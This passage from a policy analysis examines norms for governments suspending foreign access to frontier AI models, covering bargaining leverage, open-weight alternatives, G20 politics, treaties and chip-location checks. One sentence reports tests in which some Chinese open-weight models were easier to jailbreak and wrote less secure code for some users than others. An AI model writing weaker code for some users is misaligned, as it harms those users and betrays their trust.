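A determined government could still have kept both models offline. It could have called the evidence classified and given its reasons in a single sentence, or chosen testers who were likely to agree with it. After 30 days it could have announced a new danger and started again. It could also have ignored the norm. Anthropic would have had to obey the letter anyway, because breaking export-control law brings penalties and a non-binding norm offers no defence. The company could have gone to court to enforce the expiry date only if Congress had written it into American law.

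Other governments could at least have noticed most of these moves by comparing the letter with the text, seeing the deadline pass and asking for the testers' findings. A private request to the developer would have been much harder to detect. The norm covers requests as well as orders, but in September British officials learned of one such request only from the press. Anthropic could have told them, but a company that may need Washington's approval for its next model has good reason to keep quiet.

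## Would states and companies adopt such norms and keep them?

Reciprocity protects only the few recipient states that have something the United States wants. Indonesia could do little in return if the United States cut off the Jakarta bank. Many states could limit the damage by using an open-weight model, since the best are about three months behind closed models on general tests. Governments will probably accept norms on testing and incident reports sooner than limits on their power to suspend access.

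### What recipients can offer or withhold

Recipients with large markets have some bargaining power, as the EU's disputes with Washington over data transfers showed. But a recipient's threat to refuse an AI model is believable only if its users have a substitute.

The Netherlands has a stronger position than most countries because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stopping exports would still be a clumsy response to a cut-off. Chip factories could keep using the machines they already have, so American developers might not notice a shortage for a year or more, while a Dutch hospital would lose access to its AI model within minutes. Stopping exports would also harm Taiwan and South Korea, which buy many of the machines, even though the United States was responsible for the cut-off.

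Dutch cooperation is more useful if traded in advance. Amodei of Anthropic supports a new measure to limit China's access to chips, but the measure faces opposition in the Netherlands, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The Dutch government could agree to tighter controls if Washington promised notice before suspending access to AI models.

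Countries with spare electricity can offer sites for data centres. Five American cloud companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A company that builds abroad gives the host some bargaining power, because it risks losing the use of an expensive building if the two fall out. However, this only helps the host while computing power is scarce. Asia has had more capacity than it can use since the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Malaysia, for example, would now find it harder to demand concessions for a new site.

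Britain's main asset is its skill in testing. The American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. AISI also coordinates a network of ten public testing bodies, including the American one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*. But the United States can make this skill much less useful, as its September request showed. It could also match the British budget by spending about $70 million more a year.

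Several countries could ask together for a notice period that none of them could get alone, using Dutch chipmaking machines, British testers and the European market as leverage. In April, Britain's technology secretary named France, Germany and Canada as partners on AI security, Reuters reported. A coalition would have to stay together if Washington offered one member a private deal. Britain regained access for AISI on its own, which suggests that this would be difficult.

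### Open-weight models as a backup

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of AI tests. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. These figures grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights became public on 4 November.

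Other estimates are longer. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. For cyber abilities, Barry puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Public tests may also understate the gap. The analysis *how far behind are open models* found that they do so by almost a factor of two, which would turn a lag of three months into nearly six.

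The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, because Chinese developers can rent fewer advanced chips and American companies have become better at preventing distillation.

A lag of a few months matters little for much ordinary work. Suppose a hosted model saves the Jakarta bank $100,000 a month, and an open-weight model on the bank's own computers would save it $80,000. With the open-weight model as a backup, a cut-off costs the bank $20,000 a month instead of $100,000, plus the cost of keeping the backup ready. The developer risks losing the customer for good. Cyber defenders, who need the newest abilities, would lose far more from a cut-off.

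The lag also limits what a supplier state can achieve by suspending access. If anyone can download a model with the same dangerous ability after seven months, a two-year suspension of the closed model mainly hurts its customers. A 30-day suspension could still give software companies time to fix flaws. The United States could therefore accept an expiry date on suspensions without losing much security, at least for abilities that open-weight models will soon have.

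Switching models can replace one dependence with another. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out that Chinese developers are the usual choice for open weights and have to obey Beijing's laws. It also cites tests in which these models were easier to jailbreak than American ones and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. China could not take back the bank's copy, but it could stop its companies from publishing better models.

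Chinese models already compete with American ones in the United States. More than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, goes to Chinese open models, according to an industry analyst cited by MacCarthy. MacCarthy thinks the June order will make it hard to persuade other countries to give up these models. This is probably the best commercial argument for an American promise of restraint.

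The Manhattan Institute would instead exempt American developers' cooperation on security from antitrust law. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests. This could help the Jakarta bank more than a notice period would, because no later order could remove a model it had already downloaded.

### What governments want

President Trump opposes global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He wants to win the AI race against China and sees international rules as an obstacle. Talks with Beijing and pledges from American companies suit him better because other governments have no say in them.

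His administration does use non-binding international texts when it likes their content. In September it persuaded G20 ministers to endorse the Carolina Principles, which call for investment in research and easier adoption of new technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles also ask governments to regulate sector by sector and avoid creating new AI regulators. China and Russia agreed to them. An access norm could also avoid new regulators by leaving reviews to existing agencies, but it would still restrict the US government, which the Carolina Principles hardly do.

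G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The summit will probably have no separate session on AI, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. The leaders are therefore very unlikely to agree on access at the summit.

China has asked for more cooperation, and in July Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Eastland reports that shortly before the G20 ministers met, a social media account linked to Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China. Yet according to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance risks. China may want its experts to study these models without letting its companies depend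 on them. It would probably also want relief from chip controls as part of any deal. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over those controls was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. His four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Britain has good reasons to want common standards because it has few frontier developers and recently suffered a serious cyberattack.

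Burnham told the UN in September that such standards should ensure "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He seems to have meant access for testers. None of his four aims would stop a supplier state from cutting off foreign customers.

According to enikos.gr, some British officials want governments to agree first on technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. Governments would then attempt a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States or China would probably resist. The first step fits American preferences fairly well, but Burnham told Parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

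European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen also called for close international coordination at the September meeting and warned of new threats from AI, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). The Commission is unlikely to give up its powers under the AI Act in return, because they are backed by fines. It might accept American test results as additional evidence, but probably not in place of its own inspections. A notice clause would fill a gap for the EU, since the Act cannot make an American company stay in Europe.

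Many other governments worry about being left out. InfoCom reports that all 20 G20 members backed the Carolina Principles. But Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales* reports that the United States had announced it would not invite South Africa, a full member, to any meeting during its presidency. So the support was probably unanimous only among the members present. If a host can exclude a member from the G20, Indonesia has little reason to trust an AI club without written rules on membership. It might still join, because members would probably get better access than outsiders.

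### What developers want

Developers would gain from predictable rules, because foreign customers hesitate to rely on a service they could lose. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have both called for international standards and oversight, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants governments to regulate only actual harm and leave safety mainly to companies.

Developers give up little by supporting general principles. On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles call for developers and the companies that use their models to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but the document was not designed as a basis for regulation, according to The National.

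A company could make a more useful promise in its contracts, such as to tell customers immediately about any government request that affects their access, unless the law forbids it. Customers might pay more for this. But the promise would anger officials whose goodwill the company needs, so companies would probably make it only if their main competitors did the same.

### National discretion or a treaty

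Governments have good reasons to keep some freedom to act alone. Suppose US officials learn that a model can break encryption used by banks. If they announced a suspension 14 days ahead, criminals would hurry to use the model before then. The officials may also have learned of the danger from a spy whom they cannot expose, and American voters would blame them for any damage. These reasons justify acting first and explaining later, as an emergency exception allows, but not keeping a model from foreign testers for weeks after American companies have received it.

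A non-binding norm cannot stop a government from suspending access on national security grounds, and a treaty might not either. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A norm could still make some suspensions shorter or narrower if officials routinely followed its procedure, or if Congress wrote its time limits into American law.

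Supporters of a treaty can reply that voluntary promises depend too much on whoever is in office. A treaty could require each state to give developers and users a right to challenge a suspension in its courts. It would also better support lasting investments, such as a neutral data centre that holds copies of models. But US ratification normally needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump opposes even looser global rules. A treaty without the United States would not protect foreign users of American models.

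Critics also fear that voluntary norms would delay binding law. This happened less in banking and privacy, where non-binding standards gave legislators a text to copy. AI is more worrying because in 2026 the US government was still relying on voluntary promises from many of the same companies as in 2023. Negotiators could reduce the risk by setting a date on which governments must publish who kept the norm and decide whether to make it law.

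A norm could also make a closed club look legitimate. Lists of trusted partners already exist, and published criteria would make them less arbitrary. That only partly answers the concern, because members who have secured their own access may lose interest in helping anyone else.

The pace of technical change is easier to deal with. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 led the closed models by early December, so a norm that named particular models would be out of date within months. A duty to give reasons and notice would still make sense for the next model. Test methods need frequent changes, which specialists in the testing institutes can agree on faster than G20 leaders, who meet once a year.

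### What outsiders can check

Foreign customers would notice a full suspension, but they may not notice if a developer quietly gives them a weaker version of a model. They could give the model the same test questions every week and compare its scores with those American customers get. If only the foreign scores fell, the foreign customers would have grounds for a complaint, although the cause might be a technical fault.

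Inspectors can partly verify where chips are by measuring how fast they respond. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs its reply with a key that no other device has. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. It cannot be in Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

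The same chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, so inspectors would need more servers to identify the country. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, and it does not show who is renting the chip or what they run on it.

Model weights are easy to hide. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Auditors can inspect a data centre's security, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. Nobody could verify a promise that the weights will never leave a country, so a norm should require specific security measures instead.

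### When each norm would hold

| Norm | Likely to hold if | Likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for access | Refused applicants can ask which criterion they missed | Officials can refuse anyone on undisclosed security grounds |
| Notice, reasons and expiry dates | Customers can switch and national law repeats the deadlines | Governments use private requests or keep renewing emergency orders |
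| Continued service for essential users | An older or restricted model can do their work | They need the same ability that makes the model dangerous |
| Protection of hosted weights | Developers can refuse to host without independent audits | The host government seizes the site or blocks inspections |
| Checks on data-centre customers | The United States accepts them in place of a licence | Hosts do the checks but still need the licence |
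| Shared test results | Each institute finds flaws that the others miss | Supplier states delay access or keep results secret |
| Incident reports | Reporting promptly brings lighter penalties than hiding an incident | Reports lead to lawsuits and silence usually goes unnoticed |

Shared testing and incident reports have the best chance of early adoption. They match Britain's plans for the G20, and the United States would benefit from learning about flaws that foreign testers find. Checks on data-centre customers could follow if Washington made chip licences easier to get in return.

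A notice clause depends more on competition. American developers have a reason to lobby for it as long as customers can turn to open-weight models that are only a few months behind. If the lag grows to nine months or China stops publishing its best models, recipients will need the promise of notice more but have less to bargain with.
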